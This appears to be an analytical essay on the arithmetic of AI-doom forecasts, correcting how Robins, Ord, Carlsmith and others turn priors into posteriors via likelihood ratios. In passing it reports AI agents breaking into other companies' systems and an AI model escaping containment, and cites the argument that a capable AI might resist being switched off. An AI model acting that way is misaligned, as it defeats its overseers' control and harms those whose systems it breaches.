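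Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, began with a podcast's list of reasons to expect no doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". He gave most of them a probability, combined these in a flowchart and got a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. He used this as his prior and chose three Bayes factors to apply to it: 0.75 because humanity has survived many predictions of its end, 0.2 because the superforecasters in the 2023 project on AI risk gave very low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials, who know the most and presumably don't want to die, seemed calm. His result was 2.76%.

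### Multiplying the wrong quantity

The two published probabilities give

prior odds = 0.3063/0.6937 = 0.4415

posterior odds = 0.0276/0.9724 = 0.0283

implied likelihood ratio = 0.0283/0.4415 = 0.064

But the three factors multiply to 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.09. The numbers differ because Robins multiplied the probability by the factors, when a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. The correct posterior odds are 0.4415 × 0.09 = 0.0397, which is a probability of 0.0397/1.0397, or 3.8%.

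| Evidence | Stated factor | Robins's probability after this step | Ratio his step implies | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 30.63% | – | 30.63% |
| Past predictions of doom failed | 0.75 | 22.97% | 0.68 | 24.9% |
| Superforecasters' estimates are low | 0.2 | 4.59% | 0.16 | 6.2% |
| Insiders seem calm | 0.6 | 2.76% | 0.59 | 3.8% |

Multiplying a probability by a Bayes factor is an easy mistake to make after working through a flowchart, where multiplying probabilities is correct. The chance that AGI arrives and is misaligned is the chance that it arrives times the chance that it is misaligned if it does. A Bayes factor isn't the probability of a further step, so it doesn't belong in that chain. Applying the same evidence to the opposite claim can reveal the error. If the evidence multiplies the odds of doom by 0.09, it multiplies the odds of no doom by 1/0.09,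 or about 11.1. Multiplying the 69.37% probability of no doom by that factor gives an impossible 771%.

The error matters little when the probabilities are small, as with the shortcut of dividing probabilities instead of odds. Robins's method would have implied a ratio of 0.089 from a prior of 1%, which is almost right, but 0.019 from a prior of 80%, which is nearly five times too strong. A commenter, Jason, noticed that the three factors limited the answer to between 0% and 9%, whatever the flowchart produced. That limit comes entirely from the error, since the same factors applied to odds would take a 90% prior to 45%.

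The mistake matters less here than the uncertainty about the factors. Robins later said that his 95% error bars ran from about 0.1% to 80% or 90%, a range far wider than the difference between 2.8% and 3.8%. But a reader who had only the first and last figures would have calculated a likelihood ratio of 0.064 and taken it for his view of the evidence.

Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* also publishes a prior and a factor. The prior is 13%, from the prediction market Manifold. The factor is one bit of evidence for all the "weak" arguments for doom together, because most of them rephrase the same idea. Zoellner says this raises the probability to 30%, but one bit doubles the odds, from 0.149 to 0.299, which gives 23%. Reaching 30% takes a ratio of 2.9, or about 1.5 bits. Zoellner offers 30% as an upper limit, since Manifold bettors have presumably heard the arguments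 and the market price already reflects them. One commenter starts from about 50% instead, because no species has ever built something smarter than itself. The same bit of evidence would take that commenter to 67%, so most of their disagreement would remain even if they agreed on the factor.

Many forecasters give reasons without saying how much each one changed their estimate. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lowers a P(doom) from 5% to 1% and lists the considerations behind the change. The implied likelihood ratio is 0.19, but a commenter couldn't see how the considerations added up to that change, and there is no way to tell how much each one contributed.

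### Did Robins choose the factors to fit the answer?

Jason also suspected, with some reason, that Robins would have chosen different factors if the flowchart had given a different number. Before writing, Robins believed that P(doom) was between 1% and 5%, and his answer fell in the middle of that range. He acknowledged that this looks like confirmation bias but said he had been open to a different result. If he did choose the factors to match his earlier belief, the ratio of 0.064 measures only the gap between his flowchart and his gut feeling.

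A later revision partly tests whether Robins chose his factors to reach a fixed answer. Soon after publishing, he read research by the AI company Anthropic on misbehaving AI agents, which convinced him that AI was less likely to be aligned with human interests by default. He raised his starting figure to 37.5% and kept the factors, so his answer rose to 3.38%. Someone fitting the factors to a fixed answer would have lowered them. This is weak evidence, though, because with those factors the starting figure could have gone as high as 56% before the answer left his original range. The implied ratio also fell from 0.064 to 0.058, even though he hadn't changed his mind about any of the three factors.

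The podcast's host, Shapira, then challenged the factors in a debate, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He objected that Robins had picked three considerations that all lowered the estimate, and said that with a little brainstorming they could find others that would raise it, such as the mass extinctions in Earth's past. Robins thought these were weak evidence about a particular danger in the next 20 years. But Shapira's general point is a good one, because a single overlooked factor of 3 in favour of doom would raise the corrected 3.8% to 10.7%.

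The factors also overlap. Superforecasters know that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world before, and they can see how AI companies behave. Their low estimates probably already reflect both, so Robins may have counted some evidence twice. Keeping only the superforecaster factor gives 8.1%.

Shapira's sharpest question was about the failed predictions: what would people have seen before 2027 if humanity were going to die out that year? They would have seen no extinction, just as they would if humanity were going to survive, so the ratio for humanity's survival so far is 1. Robins conceded that 0.75 wasn't a proper Bayes factor but still wanted to give the point some weight. He had a better case than he made, because his examples included predictions of global totalitarianism and of running out of food, and people could have lived through either to report it. The failure of those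 predictions can be some evidence of how well humanity handles danger, although probably not much evidence about AI.

By the end of the debate, Robins had changed the factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 and his answer to 8%, while his gut feeling stayed at about 5%. This is some evidence that he wasn't fitting the calculation to his gut feeling. He was still multiplying probabilities, even though Shapira had correctly explained that the factors apply to odds. Applied to the odds, the new factors would have reduced the 38% he gave in the debate to 12%. Shapira also made a mistake when he said that going from 3% to 8% was like going from 50% to over 90%. The odds had risen by a factor of 2.8, which would raise 50% only to 74%.

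### From a factor to a weighted average

A year later, Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, called the Bayes factors "completely wrong". He dropped those for failed predictions and calm insiders. For the superforecasters, he switched to a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their forecast and 40% on his own. His flowchart now gave 42.22%, and he took the superforecasters' figure to be 0.88%, so

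0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The odds fall from 0.731 to 0.211, an implied likelihood ratio of 0.29. But with a weighted average, the implied strength of the superforecasters' opinion as evidence varies with the starting point. The next table applies the same rule to other starting points.

| Own forecast | After the 60% weighting | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.57% | 5.7 |
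| 0.88% | 0.88% | 1 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.49 |
| 20% | 8.5% | 0.37 |
| 42.22% | 17.4% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 32.5% | 0.12 |
| 99% | 40.1% | 0.007 |

If the superforecasters' opinion had a fixed likelihood ratio of 0.29, someone at 80% would fall to 54%, not to the 32.5% this rule gives. It is reasonable for people above 0.88% to come down and people below it to go up, but it is harder to see why the same opinion should be 40 times as strong against someone at 99% as against someone at 42%. No one who uses the rule can end up above 40.5%, however good their own evidence is.

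The new method is closer to the old one than Robins suggests. He describes the superforecasters' weight as down from 80% the year before, when he had used a "Bayes factor" of 0.2. The two descriptions match because he multiplied the probability by this factor, which is the same as averaging it with a forecast of zero that has 80% of the weight.

Robins mentions that he could have averaged the log-odds instead of the probabilities. With the same 60% weight, that gives 4.9% rather than 17.4%, and an implied ratio of 0.07. He calls his choice largely arbitrary, but it affects the result more than anything he learned about AI that year. The larger of two very different probabilities dominates a linear average, whereas a tiny probability has much more influence on an average of log-odds. If the superforecasters had said 0.12% instead of 0.88%, the linear average would have barely moved, from 17.4%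 to 17.0%, but the log-odds average would have dropped from 4.9% to 1.5%.

Robins's adjusted estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year. That is a sixfold increase in the odds (a factor of 6.0), which looks like fairly strong evidence of danger. But the flowchart's odds rose by a factor of only 1.2. The remaining factor of 5 comes from the way Robins adjusts the flowchart's answer, as he acknowledges.

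The average also combines forecasts of different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while Robins's flowchart is about doom and depends on AGI arriving by 2040. Killing a tenth of humanity is easier than killing everyone, so the superforecasters' figure for extinction should be lower. But doom could also mean that AI permanently takes control and leaves most people alive, which their figure doesn't include. Peter Wildeford, who took part in the 2023 project, commented on Robins's earlier post that he gives doom a 20% to 30% chance but extinction less than 5%. If superforecasters make a similar distinction, Robins is deferring to their answer to a different question.

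### How much evidence is another forecaster's opinion?

Robins says he can't assign a Bayes factor to the superforecasters' view because Bayes' theorem is "underspecified in cases like this". Their view does have a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that they would give such a low figure if doom is coming, divided by the chance that they would give it if doom isn't coming. But the theorem doesn't give those two chances, which depend on how the forecasters were selected and what they know.

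The original factor of 0.2 was based on the 0.12% forecast, but another commenter on the 2025 post noted that the study had sought out forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. Organisers who recruit sceptics will get low forecasts whether or not AI is dangerous, so the low figure alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The sceptics hardly changed their forecasts after eight weeks of argument, which is more informative.

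Robins should multiply his odds by the superforecasters' likelihood ratio only if it comes from evidence he hasn't already counted. If he and the superforecasters all started from a prior of 10%, their forecast of 0.88% implies a ratio of 0.08. If that ratio reflects facts he had never considered, independent of his own evidence, he should fall from 42% to 5.5%. If they all started from 1% instead, the ratio is 0.88, and the same kind of new evidence should lower his forecast only to 39%. But if the superforecasters were looking at the same facts as Robins, they interpreted them differently. He would then need to judge who is better at interpreting such facts, and the superforecasters' record on AI progress is poor.

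Joe Carlsmith had to decide how far to defer in a similar case. The forecasting firm Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review his report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper, the report multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, here six premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
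| AI with the relevant abilities becomes possible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is difficult | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems cause very costly failures | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first half of the argument a higher probability than Carlsmith did, and the second half a much lower one. Their overall forecast of 1% is five times the product of their median probabilities for the steps, so multiplying the probabilities doesn't always reproduce the forecast, even when every step is listed.

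Moving from Carlsmith's 5% to the superforecasters' 1% would take a likelihood ratio of 0.19, almost the same as the factor Robins first used. Carlsmith moved only a little, because the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on such long-term questions. He also considers the last premise largely a matter of ethics, on which a forecasting record gives people no special authority. That premise accounts for much of the gap. If we replace the superforecasters' 40% for it with his 95%, their 1% becomes about 2.4%, and moving there from 5% takes a ratio of 0.46.

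Carlsmith also recognised a limit on how stubborn he could be. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, low numbers had to make him less worried. As with the crux questions in the 2023 project, his possible later forecasts had to average out to his present one. Suppose he would have gone from 5% to 8% on seeing high numbers. If he had expected low numbers with 80% probability, then

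0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × (forecast after low numbers) = 5%

and he should fall to 4.25%, a ratio of 0.84. If he had thought high and low numbers equally likely, he should fall to 2%, a ratio of 0.39. Carlsmith hadn't written down a prediction, but thought he would have considered low numbers more likely. That justifies a small update. Dropping all the way to 1% would make sense at the same 80% only if high numbers would have taken him to 21%.

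He was reluctant to update because he found the written arguments unconvincing, and that reason is easier to question. He himself suggests that good forecasters' main advantage may be how they weigh considerations, which is hard to put into words. If so, the numbers contain evidence that the reviews don't, and someone who judges only the reviews will update too little.

The same rule applies to Robins's factor for calm insiders. He justified 0.6 by saying that developers are more likely to believe their work is safe if it really is. Suppose they would seem calm 90% of the time if AI is safe. A factor of 0.6 then means they would seem calm 54% of the time if it is dangerous. They would therefore be visibly alarmed 10% of the time if AI is safe and 46% of the time if it is dangerous, a ratio of 4.6 in favour of doom. By August 2026, insiders were visibly alarmed. Robins cites a statement by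 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asking the US government to help slow development. Yet he only removed the 0.6, as if the ratio were now 1.

Robins could defend a smaller correction to the original factor. Perhaps insiders stay quiet in public to protect their careers, and would seem calm 98% of the time if AI is safe and 90% of the time if it is dangerous. Their calm would then have a ratio of 0.92, which would barely change his estimate, but their alarm would have a ratio of 5. He shouldn't multiply by the full 5, because some of that alarm was a reaction to incidents he had already considered in his flowchart, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. But it is hard to justify leaving the alarm out altogether when he had once counted the calm.

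## What if the prior is vague or only partly stated?

Liam Robins gave his prior to two decimal places. Many forecasters instead give a range, a word such as "unlikely", a mixture of models or nothing at all, and readers then substitute a base rate that the forecaster may never have used. The formula produces a number in all of these cases, but that number is not always reliable.

### Ranges

Suppose a forecaster gives a prior of "somewhere between 0.1% and 5%" and a posterior of 20%. The implied likelihood ratio is 250 from the bottom of the range and 4.75 from the top. Using the middle of the range doesn't help, because the middle can be defined in more than one way. The arithmetic mean is 2.55%, which implies a ratio of 9.6, and the geometric mean is 0.71%, which implies a ratio of 35.

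It is better to report the whole range of ratios, 4.75 to 250, and work out which part the evidence can support. If the cited evidence has a ratio of at most 20, it can support the forecast only if the prior is above about 1.2%. If the range includes 1, as it did with Davidson's priors for 2036, the reader can't tell whether the evidence favours the claim.

A prior given as a round number can also stand for a range of values. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance that various dangers will destroy humanity's long-term potential, and Ord warns that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower" (quoted in Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). A commenter points out that rounding to the nearest power of ten has the same effect, since any number within a factor of √10 (about 3.2) of a power of ten rounds to it. A prior of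 "1 in 10,000" can therefore mean anything from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 3,200. Aird suspects that even this is too precise for most existential risks.

If the posterior is also a range, combining opposite ends of the two ranges can exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster's prior is 1% to 5% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 10, so the posterior is 9.2% to 34%. Going from the lowest prior to the highest posterior implies a ratio of 52, and going from the highest prior to the lowest posterior implies 1.9, but the forecaster made neither update. When the posterior was calculated from the prior, the low end of one range should be paired with the low end of the other, and likewise for the high ends.

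### Mixtures of models

Someone who can't decide between two models still has a single prior, which is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by how likely each model is to be right. Suppose a forecaster puts 80% on a model that gives an AI catastrophe a chance of one in a million, and 20% on a model that gives it 5%. The prior is

0.8 × 0.000001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0100008

or 1%. A posterior of 10% then needs a likelihood ratio of 11. A reader who mistakes the forecaster's favourite model for the prior will demand a ratio of 111,000. Averaging the ratios for the two models instead of their probabilities is nearly as bad, as it gives about 89,000.

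The tiny probability affects the answer far less than the weight on the other model does. Replacing one in a million with one in a trillion leaves the prior at 1%.

| Weight on the 5% model | Prior | Ratio needed for a 10% posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001% | 111,111 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 2,180 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 222 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 44 |
| 20% | 1% | 11 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.3 |

A commenter objected to MacAskill's argument about the most influential century on the grounds that if someone is 80% confident in a model that gives a claim almost no chance, nearly all of their probability for the claim comes from the other 20%. It then matters little how much the evidence would change the claim's probability under the favoured model.

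Under this mixture, evidence that only discredits the one-in-a-million model can raise the forecast to at most 5%, an implied likelihood ratio of 5.2. To reach 10%, the forecaster needs evidence that a catastrophe is more likely than the 5% model suggests. Suppose they find evidence that has a likelihood ratio of 11 under each model and is equally probable under both if there is no catastrophe. Their overall forecast rises to 10%, but they still give the one-in-a-million model a 73% probability. A forecaster can therefore believe that a danger is probably negligible and still give it a 10% chance without contradiction.

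### Did Ord start from the natural extinction rate?

*The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. It is tempting to treat the natural rate as his prior for AI, which gives

(0.1/0.9) / (0.0001/0.9999) = 1,111

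On Jeffreys's scale, a ratio of 1,111 is more than ten times the level that counts as "decisive". But Ord never made this update.

The natural rate comes from humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be 82%. Our survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a high natural risk, but almost no evidence about the risk from AI, which didn't exist for nearly all of that time.

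Ord draws this distinction in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He imagines someone who starts with a prior for each danger and then learns that humanity has lasted 2,000 centuries. Their estimates fall for natural dangers and stay about the same for human-made ones. Ord allows that general resilience may have helped us survive, which would be slightly reassuring about human-made dangers too. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is therefore a posterior for other dangers, not a prior for AI.

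He reached the AI figure by multiplying two probabilities. He puts the chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century at 50%, in line with surveys of AI experts and the public. If we do, he puts the chance that we lose control of our future at 20%, because the people trying to align AI with human values are finding it extremely difficult. He also rejects starting from a tiny "sceptical" prior and making others prove the danger. He thinks this rule may help science avoid false positives but isn't how a rational person forms beliefs.

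Ord doesn't state a prior for his 20%. The closest he comes is saying that the chance of humans losing control is somewhere between 5% and 95%. Moving from 5% to 20% implies a likelihood ratio of 4.75 to 1 in favour of losing control, while moving from 95% to 20% implies 76 to 1 against. Neither ratio measures the strength of his evidence, because he was describing the range of reasonable views rather than his own prior.

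The two events also differ, because Ord's 1 in 10 includes futures in which AI takes control and keeps people alive. He says he isn't claiming AI is an extinction risk. Aird adds that it is unclear which dangers "unaligned AI" covers. The term might include a malicious group using an obedient AI, or a system that upsets the balance between nuclear powers.

The ratio of 1,111 applies to anyone who starts from the natural rate and ends at 10%. For everyone else, it only measures the distance between two of Ord's numbers. Ord thinks moving from 10% to 2% wouldn't take much evidence in such an uncertain area, and the ratio for that move is indeed modest, at 5.4.

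Keeping Ord's two factors separate is more informative than dividing by the natural rate. In July 2026, he told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 50% for the whole century is therefore out of date. Even if that factor rose to 100%, the product would rise only from 10% to 20%, an implied ratio of 2.25. Progress in AI could not raise his forecast further unless his 20% chance of losing control also changed.

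### Evidence that is already in the prior

A forecaster might have given AGI a 1% chance in 2015, moved to 5% after a series of striking AI results, and then to 20% after a survey of researchers. If their essay calls 5% the prior but cites both the results and the survey, a reader would calculate an implied ratio of 4.75, which covers only the survey. The ratio for the results and the survey together is 24.75.

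This can mislead readers in two ways. If they compare 4.75 with all the evidence in the essay, that evidence will look more than sufficient, because the AI results alone had a ratio of 5.2. If they adopt the 5% as their own prior and update on both items, they count the AI results twice and end up at 57% instead of 20%. Lewis's dispute with MacAskill was also about which facts belong in the prior.

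A prior already includes an item of evidence if the forecaster would have given a different prior had the item never appeared. We can remove the item by dividing the prior odds by its likelihood ratio. For this forecaster, dividing the odds for 5% by 5.2 gives the odds for the original 1%.

Medical statisticians do something similar. Held and colleagues start with the combined results of seven trials of steroids in hospital patients with COVID-19, in which the drugs reduced the odds of death by about a third. They then reverse Bayes' theorem to remove the largest trial, RECOVERY, without repeating the whole analysis. The other six trials suggest a reduction of about a quarter, which gives them an estimate independent of RECOVERY to compare it with. Forecasters can rarely be this exact, because they have to guess each item's likelihood ratio and how much it overlaps with the other evidence.

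A prior can already account for evidence that hasn't arrived yet. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, but he told 80,000 Hours that it would be about 1 in 3 if people carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. The 1 in 6 estimate is lower because he expects that we will probably respond. Someone who adopts it and then lowers it because governments have begun to act, as Ord expected, counts the response twice. If the world kept mostly ignoring the risks, the odds should rise from 1/5 to 1/2, a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

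### Priors chosen after the conclusion

A prior worked out after the forecaster has reached a conclusion can still be good, but the forecaster may choose one that makes the conclusion look reasonable.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% probability and could defend three reference classes, with priors of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The implied likelihood ratios are 111, 11 and 2.1. If the forecaster's evidence has a ratio of about 2, they will probably find the 5% class most relevant, while a critic may prefer the 0.1% class, and neither has to be dishonest. But when a forecaster has chosen the prior last, a close match between the implied ratio and the evidence is only weak support for the forecast.

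It would help if forecasters published every reference class they considered, with a weight for each. Equal weights give a prior of 2.0% and a likelihood ratio of 5.4. Readers can also check the rate a class implies against its other members. If "powerful new technologies" each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there was a 40% chance that at least one of ten earlier technologies would cause one. None did, which is weak evidence against a 5% rate but would be strong evidence against a 50% rate.

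Dated forecasts are better still, because they don't rely on anyone's memory of their prior. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded forecasts in stages, so each participant's early forecast can serve as a prior for the arguments they heard afterwards. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that few participants changed their minds, so most updated as if the other side's case had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

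### Group medians

Panels often publish the median forecast at two dates. Dividing the later median's odds by the earlier median's odds gives a ratio that may not match any panelist's own ratio, as an example with three invented forecasters shows.

| Forecaster | Prior | Posterior | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 30% | 42 |
| Ben | 5% | 4% | 0.79 |
| Cleo | 20% | 10% | 0.44 |
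| Group median | 5% | 10% | 2.1 |

Ben and Cleo both became less confident, and the median of the three individual ratios is 0.79, which is evidence against the claim. The ratio calculated from the group's median prior and median posterior is about 2.1, which is evidence in favour, but nobody's own ratio is close to that. The median can also stay the same when individual forecasts change. If Ana went from 1% to 20%, Cleo went from 20% to 1% and Ben stayed at 5%, the median would still be 5%.

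The ratio of medians must lie between the smallest and largest individual ratios. For example, if everyone in a group of three at least doubles their odds, the median odds must at least double too. From the last row alone, a reader could conclude that at least one person had a ratio of 2.1 or more and at least one had a ratio of 2.1 or less, but not how many people did.

Even that conclusion holds only if the same people answer both times. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2022 tournament notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If Ana left our group before anyone changed their mind, the median would rise from 5% to 12.5%, which implies a ratio of 2.7 without any new evidence.

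The published confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was, so they aren't a suitable range of priors. Another commenter noticed that the 95% intervals for extinction by 2100 were surprisingly narrow, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ends. A panel could avoid most of these problems by calculating each member's likelihood ratio and publishing the median and spread.

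### Very small probabilities

A public survey of 912 college graduates showed how much the question format matters. When asked for percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them ten examples such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

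The format changes which group looks more worried. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 1%, which is a fifth of the public's first answer but 150,000 times its second.

The follow-up changed both the way people wrote the number and the examples they saw. Some of the examples were of extremely unlikely events, including the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. A commenter suggested separating the two effects by showing rare events as percentages to one group and common events as odds to another. Until someone does this, we can't tell which change had the larger effect.

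Even if the format affects experts less, they may still respond to numbers they have just seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier risk estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%. The closeness of these numbers could be coincidence or real agreement, or some participants may have started from someone else's posterior.

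An implied ratio that involves very small probabilities is unreliable unless the forecaster would accept the same probabilities in a different format. The forecaster can check this by writing both the prior and the posterior as a percentage and as "1 in X", then comparing them with familiar risks. Someone who is comfortable with 0.1% but thinks "1 in 1,000" is far too high hasn't yet settled on a probability.

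### Working backwards to the prior

If nobody can recover the prior, we can solve for it instead, as Good did in the original reverse-Bayes analysis. Take the highest likelihood ratio that the evidence could reasonably have, and then

lowest possible prior odds = posterior odds / highest defensible likelihood ratio

If the posterior is 10% and the likelihood ratio is at most 20, the prior odds must be at least 0.111/20 = 0.0056, which is a probability of 0.55%. The reader can then judge whether a prior of 0.55% or more is reasonable without guessing the forecaster's exact prior.

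| Posterior | Lowest prior if the ratio is at most 3 | At most 20 | At most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.34% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.55% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 75% | 31% | 8.3% |

Ord's 10% passes this test fairly easily. Davidson's prior for AGI by 2100 is 20%, and the lowest chance of losing control that Ord mentions is 5%. Their product is 1%, which is above 0.55%, although the definitions and dates don't match exactly. A prior of 0.01%, the natural extinction rate, fails even if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100.

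The required prior can also be expressed as a weight on a model. Someone who puts 11% probability on a model that gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the rest on models that give almost none, has a prior of about 0.55%. Many people would find it easier to decide whether the first model deserves 11% than to judge 0.55% directly.

For a very low forecast, we can instead calculate the highest prior the forecaster could have held. If a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a 0.12% chance and their evidence is at most 20 to 1 against it, their prior was at most 2.3%. Someone who considers 10% the lowest reasonable prior should then ask what other evidence the sceptic has.

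Good used the method to study whether extrasensory perception (ESP) exists, a question on which people will never agree about the prior. As Held and colleagues describe it, a person tries to guess random digits from 0 to 9. If ESP makes every guess correct, then n correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 10^n. Good asked what we would believe after various imaginary results. Someone who would still think ESP unlikely after three correct guesses must have prior odds below 1 in 1,000. Someone who would think it likely after 20 must have prior odds above 1 in 10^20.

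A forecaster who calls their prior "negligible" can answer the same question. If evidence 1,000 times as probable when the claim is true would bring them to 50%, their prior is about 0.1%. The imaginary evidence has to be something they would trust, though. Most people would suspect a trick long before the twentieth digit, and if a trick succeeds in one run in 10,000, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10,000, however many guesses are correct.

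Robert Matthews, one of Held's co-authors, developed a version for medical results that calculates how sceptical a person would have to be to remain unconvinced. To remain unconvinced by the seven steroid trials, a person would have to have been 95% sure beforehand that the drugs changed the odds of death by no more than about 13% in either direction. Readers can then check whether earlier research justified that much doubt.

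People can also abuse reverse-Bayes analysis by assuming a higher ratio to make a forecast pass. Showing several ratios, as in the table above, makes this harder. A reasonable required prior shows that someone could reach the forecast without exaggerating the evidence, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster started from that prior.

### What should a forecaster publish?

Most of these repairs would be unnecessary if forecasters recorded a few more details. An invented entry might read:

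> The claim is that by the end of 2100, AI directly causes an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The prior, written on 4 January 2027, is 1% (1 in 100). It puts 20% on a model that gives 5% and 80% on models that give almost nothing. It takes into account the effort that has gone into AI since 1956 and leaves out test results, incidents and other people's forecasts. The posterior, written on 1 March 2027, is 10% (1 in 10). The evidence is test results, with a likelihood ratio of about 4, and incidents in which AI systems escaped control, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.75 given the test results.

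The two ratios multiply to 11, as they should for a move from 1% to 10%. Readers who disagree with part of the forecast can adjust it without guessing what the forecaster meant. A reader who thinks the incidents were no more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't can remove them and get 3.9%. One who thinks the 5% model deserves a weight of only 5% can change the prior and get 2.7%.

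The date shows whether the prior came before the posterior, but not whether the forecaster already had a conclusion in mind. If they did, they should give that earlier forecast too. Panels could publish the same details for each member anonymously, with the member's prior and posterior in the same row.

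## Does the calculation make sense when the evidence is an argument?

Test results and incidents are events, so we can ask how often they would happen if a claim were false. But much of the case for AI risk is reasoning from facts that people already knew. For example, an AI system with almost any goal is less likely to reach it if someone switches the system off, so a capable system might resist being switched off. A forecaster who goes from 1% to 10% after reading this argument has an implied likelihood ratio of 11, but they haven't observed anything new about AI.

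Strictly speaking, Bayes' theorem leaves no room for an argument to change someone's forecast if it only draws out what follows from facts they already accept. The theorem describes a person who has already seen every logical consequence of their beliefs. Probability theory requires them to give every logical truth a probability of 100%, because anyone who bets against one loses whatever happens. They were therefore already certain that the argument's conclusion follows from those facts, and reading the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. No real person knows all the consequences of their beliefs, and Daniel Garber points out in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that it is no more irrational not to know the first prime number above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

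### Facts that everyone already knew

Garber was answering a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. In 1915, Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Physicists regard this as strong evidence. But Einstein was already certain of the drift, so its probability was 1 with or without his theory. Writing T for the theory and E for the drift,

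P(T given E) = P(T) × P(E given T) / P(E) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T)

The known fact can't change the probability of the theory. In the odds form, the likelihood ratio is also 1/1.

One of the two questions Garber separates is whether the drift supports the theory at all. We can answer it by imagining someone who hasn't heard of the drift and asking how much learning about it would change their confidence in the theory. Davidson does the same with a person who has been in isolation since 1956. We have to specify what this person doesn't know, though, because we also need to decide what else they would believe.

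Einstein himself already knew about the drift in 1915, yet he became more confident in his theory that year. Garber argues that this was because he learned that his theory implied the drift. Similarly, someone who knew that an AI model had escaped its containment in July 2026 might become more confident in an older theory of power-seeking AI after learning that it implies such escapes. Such a discovery wouldn't raise their confidence in a theory that somebody constructed in August 2026 to explain the escape, because that theory's starting probability already reflects how well it fits.

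For this to work, "T implies E" must have a probability below 1 before anyone has checked it. Garber allows this by giving up the idea of a single probability function that covers everything a scientist could ever say. He treats Bayesian reasoning as a "hand-held calculator" into which we enter only the statements relevant to the problem. "T implies E" is entered as a single statement, without analyzing its logical structure. He adds one rule, that anyone certain of A and certain that A implies B must also be certain of B. He then proves that a person can follow this rule and the ordinary laws of probability while remaining uncertain about what implies what.

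An argument can have a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1% and thinks a particular argument has a 50% chance of holding up if AI will cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance if it won't. Finding that the argument holds up has a ratio of 5 and raises the forecast to 4.8%. Finding a fatal gap has a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and lowers the forecast to 0.56%. MacAskill in effect used this approach when he gave informal arguments about AI a ratio of at most 100. The forecaster can also be wrong about whether the argument holds up, so the ratio is still limited by how often wrong arguments convince people.

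Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* describes another way around the problem, from the philosopher Marc Lange. A weather forecaster wants to justify an 80% probability of rain without snow. She begins with probabilities her audience grants her as a "free move", then adds the barometer reading and her other evidence one item at a time, stating how much weight each deserves. If she doesn't arrive at 80%, her forecast isn't justified. She believes 80% throughout, so the steps are stages of her argument and not changes in her belief.

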